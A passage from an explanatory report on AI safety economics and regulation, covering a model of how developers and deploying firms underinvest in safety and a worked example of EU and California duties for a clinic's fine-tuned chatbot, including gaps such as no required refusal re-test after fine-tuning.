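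Competition generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs takes customers from its rivals. The developer may invest too little. Its work helps every firm, but it negotiates with them one at a time and captures only part of the benefit. If it charges subscriptions and the firms still add some data, Tsoy's formulas imply that

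developer's investment / investment that maximises industry profit = φ^(1/(1−ρ)),

where φ is the developer's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. With φ and ρ both at 0.5, the developer invests only a quarter as much as would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more, but separate negotiations give them no way to arrange it.

In this model, a legal minimum for either the developer or the firms never lowers combined safety, and raises it if the minimum is high enough. In an earlier model by other researchers, with one developer and one firm, weak regulation could lower safety. In the newer model, very strict rules can still drive the developer out of the market or lead firms not to use AI. Fines raise safety but reduce profits, and subsidies raise it using public money.

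Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, treats the firms as alike and assumes that regulators can enforce the rules perfectly. The last assumption matters most for verification, because an auditor often can't measure what a developer did. The formula also adds the two firms' efforts, but the refusal experiments show that fine-tuning can unintentionally undo the developer's work. The results are therefore better evidence about toxic remarks or unqualified advice, where more training usually helps, than about a safeguard that fine-tuning can erase.

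### What the rules ask for the clinic's chatbot

Suppose that the clinic is in the EU, and that the software company both fine-tunes the chatbot and runs it for the clinic. The company first has to find out whether it has become a provider of a general-purpose model. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. If it trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 million tokens, it used

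6 × 8 billion × 15 million ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

about 46,000 times below even the lower fallback threshold. It escapes the duties of a model provider but is probably the provider of an AI system, which has duties of its own.

| What the company is asked to do | What it can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Establish whether it is a model provider (EU) | Its own computation | The base model's computation, unless it can estimate it |
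| Tell patients that they are talking to an AI system (EU) | The notice in the chatbot | Nothing |
| Make sure its staff understand AI (EU; it should check the wording after the 2026 amendment) | What its staff know | Nothing |
| Meet the high-risk duties from 2027 or 2028, if the chatbot qualifies (EU) | Its own data, tests and incident logs | How others built the base model |
| Pay for harm from a defective product (EU) | Its own test results | That the base model has no hidden flaws |
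| Publish a data summary, if it offers the chatbot to the public in California | The nurses' conversations | The pretraining data, if it has to describe them |
| Manage misuse of its product (voluntary guidance) | Refusals, filters and conversation logs | The developer's account of its filtering and safety tests |

The nudification ban is easy to satisfy if the chatbot can't produce images. If EU law classes the chatbot as a medical device, for instance because it assesses symptoms, medical device rules also apply.

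Several useful checks appear in none of the binding rules that apply to this chatbot today:

- No rule requires the dataset builder to certify the pretraining data.
- No rule requires anyone to confirm that the base model is the one its documentation names.
- No rule requires a test for dangerous knowledge if the base model falls below the systemic-risk threshold.
- No rule requires the company to repeat the refusal test after fine-tuning.
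- No rule makes anyone compare misuse of this chatbot with the same person's activity on other services.

The missing refusal test is the easiest of these gaps to close, because the company has both sets of weights and needs only a few hundred prompts. The clinic could require the test in its contract and ask for the results before the chatbot goes live.
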